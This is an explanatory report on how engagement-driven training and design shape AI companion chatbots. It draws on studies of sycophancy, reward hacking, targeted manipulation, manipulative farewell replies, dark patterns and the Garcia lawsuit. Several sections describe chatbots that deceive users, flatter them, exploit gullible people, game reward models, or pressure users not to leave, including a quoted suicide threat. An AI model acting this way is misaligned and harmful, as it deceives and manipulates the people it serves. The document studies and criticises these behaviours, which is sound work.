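This reward also failed once. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time in conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time in conversations from internal testing. When Meta deployed the model, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the chatbot had learned to score well with the reward model in ways that did not appeal to people. They decided that future versions should win less than 65% of such comparisons, and ideally about 60%.

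The paper reports that later versions respected the limit, but its results show version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, at 68.1%. Unlike version 12, version 14 also won most comparisons on internal conversations. Disagreement between the two sets of conversations may therefore be a better warning sign than a high score.

Changing the reward model does not always remove an unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so it could not reward their use. The chatbot's average use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

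Nie and colleagues mention entertainment, social connection and well-being as purposes of these conversations. Their published evaluation covers engagement, safety, refusals, tone, formatting, faithfulness to the character, and standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but not users' well-being, such as loneliness or regret about time spent. "Positive sentiment" rose from 47% to 63% by version 8, but this measures the chatbot's replies, not the users' mood.

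### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a reward based on user feedback helped make an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of what was true or good for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

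OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment covered several simultaneous changes, so it does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

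Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, its other evaluations looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. The company relied on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B test could hardly have settled the matter, because it used ratings and usage patterns. Training had just optimised the model partly for ratings, so a model that flattered people into approving of it would do well in both training and the test.

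Whether users want more flattery is less clear than the episode suggests. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of 500 participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one and a challenging one. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot that researchers had made more sycophantic than its normal version. The results are compatible if people enjoy agreement only up to a point and ordinary models already reach it. In that case, competition for users would not push sycophancy up without limit. Still, a minority of users might reward a chatbot for encouraging something dangerous, and an average preference would not reveal this.

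### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied that minority in a simulation. They started with a small Llama 3 model from Meta that had safety training and behaved well in most of their scenarios. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers used the best- and worst-rated conversations to train the chatbot, and repeated the process for several rounds.

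In one scenario, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. In another, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. The researchers first assumed that all users could be "gamed", meaning a harmful reply could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and the booking chatbot was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

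The researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even without an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

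Such targeting follows from the way training adds up rewards. Suppose honest advice pleases 98 users in 100 and encouragement pleases the other two. A chatbot that treats everyone alike must disappoint one group, while one that can tell the groups apart earns a high rating from all 100. To do so, it needs only some clue in the conversation, and a companion app's stored memory would contain many. Paid annotators are harder to target this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person judging its reply.

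The behaviour was also hard to detect and remove. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2% gameable users. The researchers added safety examples until they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful replies. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and began talking people out of travelling instead.

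Williams and colleagues found similar harm after training models from Google's Gemma 2 family with up to 27 billion parameters. Their evidence still has serious limits. All the users were simulated, so the results show what happens if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real users do. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, while a companion relationship can last for months. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

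A follow-up paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), found that the risk depends heavily on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using simulated users, half of whom were gameable. Larger models exploited those users less in the therapy scenario, but more on political questions and when a general-purpose chatbot gave advice about trying something harmful for the first time.

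To find the source of the difference, the researchers changed the advice scenario step by step until it resembled therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. Larger models seemed to respond better to clear reasons for caution, but they were also better at detecting when a user wanted approval. The study did not test companion characters, but most are cast as friends or lovers, so they may lack the cue that made the larger models careful.

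Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models without safety training, even much larger ones, exploited users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models, so the protection in the therapy scenario came from safety training rather than size. Models could also earn reward without causing harm. In both advice scenarios, for example, asking the user a question raised the score. The study tested small models from 2023 and 2024 on simulated users, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

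### Evidence from real users

Research on real conversations gives some support to the assumption that people approve of replies that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, and some users soon said they regretted sending them.

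Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. They also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

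People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and they usually rate before they know how things turn out. Most of the flagged conversations showed a risk of harm rather than actual harm, and some users may have had good reasons to defer to the AI. The study did not train a model on the ratings. It shows that real feedback can favour troubling replies, a condition that Williams and colleagues had to simulate. Neither this study nor the work by Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether a current commercial model, trained on real users' ratings, learns to single out vulnerable people.

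### Rewarding later outcomes

One possible remedy is to reward a model for outcomes beyond its next reply. *Position* (2026) argues that comparisons within a single session favour whatever feels most supportive at that moment, even if it leaves the user worse off later. Developers rarely measure those later outcomes, and they are hard to turn into a frequent training signal.

A chatbot can still exploit a reward model when its score covers a longer stretch of conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training in which a chatbot held whole conversations with a simulated user and received the average score of its replies. Each score still came from a reward model that was easy to fool, and the chatbot exploited it, partly with the same tricks that had worked for single replies, such as stacking several questions in one message.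 Meta's hearts had the opposite effect on questions, making them rarer.

Retention covers a longer period, but Han and colleagues warn that outcomes this distant are much harder to predict from a single reply. A user may come back next week for many reasons unrelated to what the chatbot said today. Like other measures of use, retention does not show whether the user benefited.

Measuring wellbeing would be easier than training a model on it. Chai already followed randomly assigned groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days in its retention tests. It could have sent those groups a short survey on day 30 about loneliness, sleep and regret, although people who had left the app would have been harder to reach. Comparing the answers would have given Chai some idea of whether the reward model that brought more people back also left them better off.

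## Conversation and interface tactics that prolong use

Companion apps prolong use through what their characters say and through features such as rewards, notifications and paid extras. Researchers have most closely studied a tactic that apps use when a user says goodbye. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined it in an audit of six apps and in three experiments with about 3,300 US adults.

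Some users say goodbye before closing the app. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 11% to 20% of users explicitly did so, depending on the data set. After longer conversations, the share exceeded half on some apps. When users say goodbye, the company learns that they are about to leave while it can still respond.

### Replies to a goodbye

The Harvard team tested five popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai. For contrast, they added Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, because they expected an app with that purpose to let users leave. They held 200 short conversations on each app, 1,200 in all. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two team members classified the app's reply.

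The five companion apps tried to keep the user in the conversation in 374 of 1,000 replies. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, which was not one of the five, never did this.

The first draft of the study gave the overall rate as 43%. Adding Chai probably accounts for the change, since the other four companion apps average 43.4% and all five average 37.4%. Including Flourish as well would give 31%.

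| Tactic | Example | Share of the 374 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on with the previous topic | 3% |

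The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. If the goodbye rates above held on these apps, users would get one of these replies in roughly 4% to 7% of all departures, and more often after long conversations.

Four exchanges show how an app treats a new user. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had a romantic AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Companions coaxed users into talking longer, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study shows that such behaviour also occurs in relationships that matter to the user, but it can't show how common it is, because the researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their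 companions online.

### Why people stayed

In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the Harvard team built on OpenAI's GPT-4, then chose and sent a farewell. Jessie replied with a plain goodbye or one of five tactics (the team did not include ignoring the goodbye), and participants could leave or talk for up to ten more minutes. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell on a fictional app and rated the company on 100-point scales.

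| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 17 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 17 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 31 |

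All five tactics increased use. The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for messages sent after a fear-of-missing-out reply ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). It is large partly because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost no messages. The most effective tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

Participants also rated their feelings just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time, probably because annoyed people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra messages or time. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had written again. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person answered politely.

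The second experiment gives the clearest evidence on enjoyment. Its 1,160 participants talked for five or 15 minutes and then received either a plain goodbye or the fear-of-missing-out line. The line raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points, while enjoyment stayed between 56 and 58 in every group. The length of the conversation made no difference, so the tactic does not depend on a bond with the character.

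The study setting may have inflated these effects. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave, and people in a paid study have already set aside the time. Someone who needs to be elsewhere might ignore the same message.

But the experiments could also understate the power of guilt, because people feel little obligation to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that such farewells trigger the human impulse to look after others, and predicts that they will work better on users who are already attached. It takes little to trigger this impulse. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if neglected. Owners cared for it even though they knew it wasn't alive.

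### What the company loses

The ratings in the third experiment suggest that crude tactics are bad for business. The restraint and emotional neglect tactics made people much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally responsible. Pressure to respond made them more inclined to quit and to warn others. The ratings are laypeople's opinions about a fictional company, so they measure anger more than legal risk, and people who say they would quit often don't.

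A company that tracks only session length would miss this loss. In the first experiment, a third of those who wrote back after the restraint line reacted badly, with replies like "Are you threatening me?" Each of those replies counts as engagement. The loss shows up weeks later, in a different statistic, when the user doesn't renew.

Manipulative farewells can prolong use and still lower a user's value to the company. Suppose they add an hour of use a month for the subscriber worth 40 dollars in the earlier worked example, but cut monthly retention from 80% to 78%. The subscriber's value falls to about 36 dollars, although average session length rises. Even an advertising-funded user would be worth slightly less, 5.59 dollars instead of 6.

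That gives companies a reason to avoid only the crude tactics. The fear-of-missing-out line prolonged use the most and did the company no measurable harm, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company acting in its own interest would therefore drop the threats but keep teasers like this one. De Freitas told Karpas that the tactics people fail to notice are "particularly pernicious" for that reason, and suggested that regulators define which ones are acceptable.

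### Courtesy, persuasion and manipulation

Some of these replies are what a polite person would say. A guest who announces that they are leaving will often hear "Already?", and most take it as a compliment. *Everything Counts* (2025), a close analysis of people talking to a robot, describes a bare goodbye as abrupt by human standards, because people normally lead up to leaving. When a man wished the robot a good day, it asked whether he had to leave, and he apologised and explained that he did. The farewells in the Harvard audit were just as abrupt.

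This defence works for part of the 37%. "You're leaving already?" and "Are you going somewhere?" belong to the two categories closest to ordinary manners. Without those categories, the rate falls to between 17% and 20% of farewells. Role-play also complicates the count. One of the audit's farewells, "It's time for me to head out", could be a line in the story, and a user who has chosen a possessive vampire character may enjoy having it take their arm when they try to leave.

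A companion can be courteous without holding the user back, though. In the first experiment's plain goodbye, Jessie warmly told the user to take care and wished them a calm and peaceful day. People then left within about 16 seconds on average.

Persuasion gives people a reason they can weigh for themselves, while manipulation exploits a weakness or hides its purpose. "We could finish the chapter tonight, it's about ten minutes" is persuasion if it is true. "I need you" is not persuasion, because the language model doesn't run between messages and nothing is waiting for the user to return. A teaser about "one more thing" is harder to classify because it may not contain a lie.

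Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the farewell research, reports that curiosity prolongs use less when people perceive an intent to manipulate them. An honest reason to stay should lose little of its effect when the user knows its purpose, so by this test the teaser is at least partly manipulative.

### Designed, learned or imitated

A character might say "Don't go" because someone at the company instructed it to, because training rewarded replies that kept people talking, or because the model learned from novels and chat logs in which lovers beg each other to stay. The audit recorded only the replies, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

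Internal records would show whether the company designed characters to discourage users from leaving. It did if the operator's standing instructions call for this behaviour and the behaviour stops when engineers delete them. On sites where users write the characters, the instruction could also come from a user who described a clingy girlfriend. The team picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and the behaviour was most frequent on the first two.

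A company could test whether engagement training changes how its model responds to farewells by sending it the same farewells before and after training and comparing the replies. It could also check whether its reward model scores a teaser higher than a plain goodbye. Training can clearly change how a chatbot ends conversations, since Meta's experiment with heart reactions produced a model that said goodbye too often.

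Chai does not fit this explanation well. It trained a reward model in 2023 on whether users kept talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five companion apps. That training may favour such lines less than its labelling rule suggests. Chai may also have changed its methods by 2025, or the API the researchers used may have skipped the step that selects a reply.

Imitation is the easiest explanation for outsiders to test. They can have an open model with no engagement training play a clingy character, then count how often it resists when a user says goodbye. If it resists as often as the commercial apps do, imitation is enough to explain the apps' behavior.

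In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria accept that such behaviour can emerge unintentionally, but add that differences between platforms still point to design choices. Flourish's clean record supports their view because it shows that an app can avoid these replies, though it is only one app and differs from the others in more than its business model. Regardless of how such replies originate, a company that finds them in its logs and does nothing to stop them has also made a choice.

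### Features around the conversation

Designers call a feature a dark pattern when it steers users toward the company's interest and against their own intention. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to apply whether or not the designer meant harm. Joshi and colleagues collected dark patterns that researchers had described in websites, games and social media, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and arrived at 37 in five groups.

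| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | A chatbot promises to keep a secret that company staff may be able to read |
| Informationally misleading design | Replika advertises "a companion that truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | An app rewards people for logging in every day |
| False social and emotional connection | A chatbot describes a film that it claims to have watched |
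| Incentivised and coercive monetisation | A companion sends a blurred picture that only subscribers can open |

The list is more useful for seeing which patterns are possible than for judging how common they are. Joshi and colleagues illustrate many of them with a single screenshot or news story. For a few, such as timing advertisements for moments when a user is vulnerable, they found no evidence that any chatbot company uses them.

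Rauh and colleagues audited fewer products more systematically. They recorded scripted sessions on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, before and after paying. Two researchers independently annotated each app's later sessions. All five apps had substantial dark patterns aimed at spending or engagement. The team counted 87 cases in which an app misled users or hid or delayed information they needed.

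A chatbot can use teasers to make users curious at any point in a conversation, not just when they say goodbye. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT answer that ends by offering to reveal something if the user wants to hear it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a related tactic, "interaction padding", in which the chatbot gives wordy replies or asks too many follow-up questions. Follow-up questions are often useful, so this tactic is difficult to distinguish from good service.

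**Unprompted messages.** Notifications reach people after they have left an app. On Linky, Rauh and colleagues received messages from strangers who might have been people or AI characters. HiWaifu prompts users to chat with similar characters whenever they close a conversation. Dating apps used such messages earlier. Chen and Hiniker describe "someone likes you" notifications that led to a permanent order against Match Group from the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Users may want some unprompted messages, such as a companion asking how an exam went. Whether the messages are a problem depends largely on whether the user asked for them and can easily stop them.

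**Streaks.** Replika rewards users for logging in on consecutive days, and they can spend the reward on their companion's clothes, furniture or personality. Because a streak depends on days rather than hours of use, it raises the daily user count even if people open the app for only ten seconds to keep their streak. In Meta's terms, this increases breadth without depth, which suits a company that sells subscriptions.

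**Affection scores.** Some apps display the relationship as a number. Ani, an anime-style companion in xAI's Grok app, had an affection meter that rose with the user's attention, and higher levels unlocked sexualised content. Rauh and colleagues found that levels and similar game features were common in the apps they studied. These scores track use, but apps present them as measures of feeling. They also give people something to lose by leaving, since their progress does not transfer to another app or to a person.

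**Paid intimacy and memory.** Joshi and colleagues cite a complaint that a Replika companion sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" and, when the user couldn't open them, replied that "maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". The sales pitch came from the character, so declining it meant disappointing a partner. Charging for memory could put more pressure on users, because a company could threaten to erase their shared history with a companion unless they pay. Joshi and colleagues had not seen a chatbot company do this, but they suggest that people might pay to avoid the kind of distress that followed the retirement of GPT-4o, which one user called the slow death of a two-year bond.

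**Obstacles to leaving.** ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break during a long session, but the button to keep chatting is large and black, while the option to stop is small text reading "This was helpful". Deleting an account can be harder than ending a session. Joshi and colleagues cite Meta and Google, which keep some data until a user deletes their accounts across the company's services. A companion character can also make leaving harder, as the suicide threat in Chen and Hiniker's study shows. Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies make deletion simple, remove guilt-inducing prompts, let conversations end naturally and show people how much time they spend.

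### Testing models for attachment

Researchers use benchmarks to try to measure these tendencies before a model reaches users. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) drew on psychological theory and users' own accounts to list 31 companionship behaviours in four categories. They wrote 368 prompts, about 12 for each behaviour, and classified every reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary, or neutral.

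Suppose a user writes to an AI companion, "You're the only one who understands me." The reply "And I always will" reinforces the attachment. The reply "I'm glad this helps, but I'm an AI, and your sister might want to hear this too" keeps a boundary. A reply that moves on to practical advice is neutral.

Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 and found that reinforcing replies were much more common than boundary-keeping ones in all four, although the models differed markedly. None of the four is a dedicated companion, so a model can encourage attachment without a romantic persona or a companion company's training. This gives some support to the view that imitation, or ordinary training to be agreeable, explains part of what companion apps do.

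A reinforcing reply isn't necessarily harmful, and a model could score well on boundaries by being cold. Kaffee and colleagues similarly write that both boundaries and emotional support matter to users' wellbeing. The scores also depend on the judge. The original benchmark used one AI judge, which read each reply once. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the benchmark's measures, including isolation and retention, with a panel of three AI judges. All three disagreed in only about 1.6% of judgements, so the labels seem fairly stable, though AI judges may make the same mistakes.

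*DarkBench* (2025), a test of dark patterns in language models, left out confirmshaming, which means wording a choice so that people feel ashamed to refuse. Its designers thought chatbots rarely manipulated emotions in that way. The same year, the Harvard team found guilt appeals on companion apps. Both may be right, since DarkBench tests language models, not the characters companies build on them.

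*CompanionSafe* (2026) comes closer to those products by testing ten models in multi-turn companion conversations. Even models with strong general safety remained prone to controlling behavior, manipulation and other relationship-specific faults. The project also used these failures to train a filter that detects such replies. None of these benchmarks tests a commercial app with its own instructions, memory and notifications. Researchers could do so by repeating the Harvard audit with the same farewells, which would also show whether the 37% has changed since 2025.

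## Entertainment: role-play, romance and characters made by users

On a role-play app, a transcript alone often doesn't show whether anything has gone wrong, because a character who begs the user to stay may be following a story the user chose.

### How a role-play platform works

Users write many of the characters themselves. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, summarises the plaintiff's account of how this works on Character.AI. A user enters a name, a description and a definition, then keeps the character private or shares it. Users can also write a persona for themselves, which affects how characters treat them. Michigan Public (2024) reported that users had made millions of characters, including imitations of celebrities, parents, girlfriends and therapists, as well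 as concepts such as "unrequited love".

A user may describe a character only as "a jealous queen", and the company's model then writes all her lines. The plaintiff in the Florida case alleged that characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. If that is true, the queen is partly the company's work, even though the user chose to make her jealous.

The app also recommends characters to people who would rather not write one. According to the plaintiff, characters presented as mental health professionals were among those it recommended most often. If a feed favours characters that get the most messages or return visits, clingy characters will tend to rank above those that let users leave, even if nobody at the company prefers them.

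### A story without a last page

A novelist earns nothing more when a reader takes an extra week to finish the book, and has good reason to give it a satisfying end. A television series on a subscription service is closer to role-play, because the company wants viewers to keep paying and the writers end episodes on cliffhangers. Unlike role-play, though, a series gives every viewer the same cliffhangers and eventually runs out of episodes.

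A role-play app produces the next scene whenever the user writes, and the computing costs a few cents an hour. It can tailor a cliffhanger to one person and deliver it just as that person is about to leave. Most novels build toward an ending, but an ending is a risk for a company that depends on return visits. A reward model like Chai's, trained on whether users kept writing, would also tend to give a final scene a low score.

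Users can write an ending themselves, and a story isn't harmful just because it is endless. Soap operas run for decades, and friends play the same *Dungeons & Dragons* campaign for years. But a session of a campaign ends when the other players get tired and go home. A chatbot can keep replying, so the user has to decide when to stop, often in the middle of a scene.

### What the fictional frame does

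In fiction, people are free to say things they don't mean. Adults who choose a horror story or a doomed romance expect cruelty, jealousy and death, and a villain who was always considerate would spoil the story. An app that blocked all dark material would exclude much of what people look for in novels and films.

A user in real distress may write the same words as a user playing a character in distress. If someone playing a besieged knight types "I can't do this any more," it may be the knight's line, the user's own feeling, or both. When Nguyen and colleagues studied emotional reliance in 155 donated chat transcripts, they set aside 41 that consisted entirely of storytelling, because what people write in a role-play may not reflect their state of mind. Conversations that move between story and real life are even harder to interpret.

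Software can look for clues that a user's distress is real, such as a mention of school or a sudden switch from a character's voice to the user's own, or it can pause the story and ask. But if real distress is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose users send a million messages about wanting to die, of which 1,000 are sincere. A detector that catches 90% of the sincere messages and wrongly flags 5% of the fictional ones will catch 900 sincere messages and interrupt stories over 49,950 fictional ones.

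Interrupting about 55 stories to reach one person in danger may well be worthwhile, because users can resume a story, though they may resent the interruption. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who shared good news with a companion called Riku. Riku replied that the user also needed to meet people and tell them such things, and the user was "in shock". A company sees the drop in engagement from such interruptions the same day, but it may never learn about a person whose distress its software missed.

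### Roles, benefits and signs of addiction

Agarwal and colleagues also examined what roles people say companions play, and what users say they gain and lose. They collected 248,830 posts, written up to October 2025, from seven Reddit communities. About 62% came from a Replika community and 28% from a Character.AI community, where the team collected only popular posts.

A language model, Llama 3.3, did most of the analysis in four steps.

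1. It extracted 8,207 interactions, meaning exchanges in which a person expressed a need and the companion responded.
2. It gave each interaction one role by completing the sentence "AI is like [role] because [reason]". The researchers grouped similar reasons and arrived at ten roles.
3. It listed the benefits and harms that each user described.
4. It looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, adapted from a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. They include using the companion to change one's mood, thinking about it constantly, damage to the rest of one's life, and failed attempts to stop.

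Friends made up 36% of the interactions and romantic partners 31%. Coaches, including mentors and guides, made up 13%. The other roles were guardian, therapist, artist, twin, soulmate, philosopher and caretaker. A "twin" is a companion the user experiences as deeply similar to themselves.

| Role | Benefits that stood out | Harms that stood out | Addiction signs (share of the role's interactions) |
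|---|---|---|---|
| Soulmate, romantic partner, friend | Emotional connection and intimacy | Emotional upset, crossed boundaries, harm to relationships | Companion dominates thoughts and behaviour: soulmate 32%, romantic partner 29%. Life disruption: friend 17% |
| Coach, guardian, caretaker | Guidance, protection, practical help | Safety problems, failed conversations, control or aggression | Life disruption: coach 25%, guardian 19% |
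| Artist, philosopher | Creativity and curiosity | Echo chambers, manipulation, misunderstandings | None singled out |
| Twin | Self-discovery | Confusion about identity, discomfort | None singled out |

Emotional support was the most widespread benefit, and emotional distress was the most widespread harm. Mood change was the most common sign of addiction overall and appeared in 38% of interactions with romantic partner characters. The study mainly reports how people talked to therapist characters, whom they trusted more and asked for knowledge more often than characters in most other roles.

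The result for coaches is surprising, because a mentor sounds safer than a lover. Perhaps people follow a coach's bad advice. But people also look for a coach when their work or relationships are already in trouble, so their posts would mention disruption that the companion didn't cause. Someone in love with a companion might also withdraw from friends without describing this as harm. The study found associations between roles and reported experiences, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

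The addiction signs deserve particular caution. In one post, a user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was left "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The researchers give this as an example of two addiction signs, mood change and constant preoccupation, but an ordinary crush would also fit that description. The model's labels for addiction signs matched human judgements in 80% of a small sample, compared with 93% for benefits and for harms. Across all the posts, the model labelled an average of 1.4 benefits and 1.3 harms per interaction, so it may have labelled too many of both.

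Some of the percentages also come from small groups. Soulmates account for 1.76% of interactions, or about 144, and one enthusiastic user may have contributed several. People who post about their companions are probably more devoted, or more upset, than those who don't. Agarwal and colleagues suggest stricter rules for high-risk roles such as romantic partners, but their figures on life disruption are worst for coaches, which doesn't support that ranking. Safeguards designed for romance may therefore miss the problems of a product that gives advice.

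### The case for this use

Role-play lets people write fiction with a partner that replies at once, even when their writing is clumsy. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, creative activities were a more common reason for starting than companionship. Users can try out a plot, a dialect or a villain's point of view and abandon it without letting down other writers.

Romantic and sexual role-play lets adults explore what they want without involving another person. Someone unsure of their sexuality, or returning to intimacy after a bad relationship, can stop the scene at any point without facing rejection or pressure. Adults already do something similar with erotic novels, and the case for allowing it with a chatbot depends more on their freedom to choose than on measured benefits. Nguyen and colleagues likewise write that intimacy with an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's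 well-being or autonomy.

This freedom has limits. A character modelled on a real singer or a former girlfriend involves someone who never agreed to take part. Role-play is also less private than reading a novel, because the company stores the scenes. Character.AI's pending sale, for example, includes adult users' chat histories.

Comfort may matter most to people with few other outlets, such as those who are isolated, ill or afraid of being judged. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, one user with an eating disorder credited a companion called Eleanor with encouraging them to eat and keep taking their medication. Such accounts don't show how the person would have fared without the companion, but they are a reason not to treat attachment itself as harmful. Michigan Public noted that companies described these apps as outlets for emotional support, and companies that do so can hardly expect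 users to treat everything a companion says as fiction.

### Minors and the Garcia case

The arguments about adult choice don't apply to children, who have used the same apps. Character.AI was rated suitable for ages 12 and over until August 2024. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, and points out that apps allowing romantic or sexual role-play are popular with them. Most of the detailed evidence of harm to minors comes from lawsuits, which describe individual cases and can't show how common such harm is.

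In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February. Garcia alleged that he became addicted to the company's app within a couple of months, mainly through characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from family life, gave up basketball and paid for a subscription. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media.

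Two conversations in the court's summary show how the fictional frame can hide danger. In one, Sewell wrote to the character Daenerys that his world was cruel and he was meaningless in it, but promised to keep living so that they could be together again. The character asked him to stay faithful to her. In the last conversation, he asked what would happen if he came home to her right now, and the character told him to. Within the story, "home" could simply mean being with her. Garcia alleged that the reply encouraged him to die. A filter that checked only the final messages would have found no mention of death, but one that also checked the earlier promise might have flagged the danger.

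The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States, also protects users' right to read. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on *Dungeons & Dragons*. The Free Speech Center reports that the company's lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, and that the company said it cared deeply about users' safety.

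Judge Anne Conway settled several preliminary questions in a May 2025 ruling. She did not find that the app had caused Sewell's death, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

- **Speech.** The company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which have constitutional protection. She answered that games are protected because they express ideas, and that the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model do the same.
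- **Product liability.** The app counted as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design, and not the ideas expressed in the conversations. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms.
- **Remaining claims.** Most of them could proceed, including negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and a claim that Google had aided the company. Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

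Plaintiffs in other cases could also use the distinction between design and content to challenge a lack of age checks without asking a court to ban a sad or violent story. But the distinction may be hard to maintain, because the way a character speaks is both a design choice and part of the fiction.

The free-speech group FIRE objected to the ruling, and its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who opposes holding AI developers liable without proof of fault, as Garcia sought. He argues that courts can't foresee all the consequences, and that such liability would discourage systems that do more good than harm.

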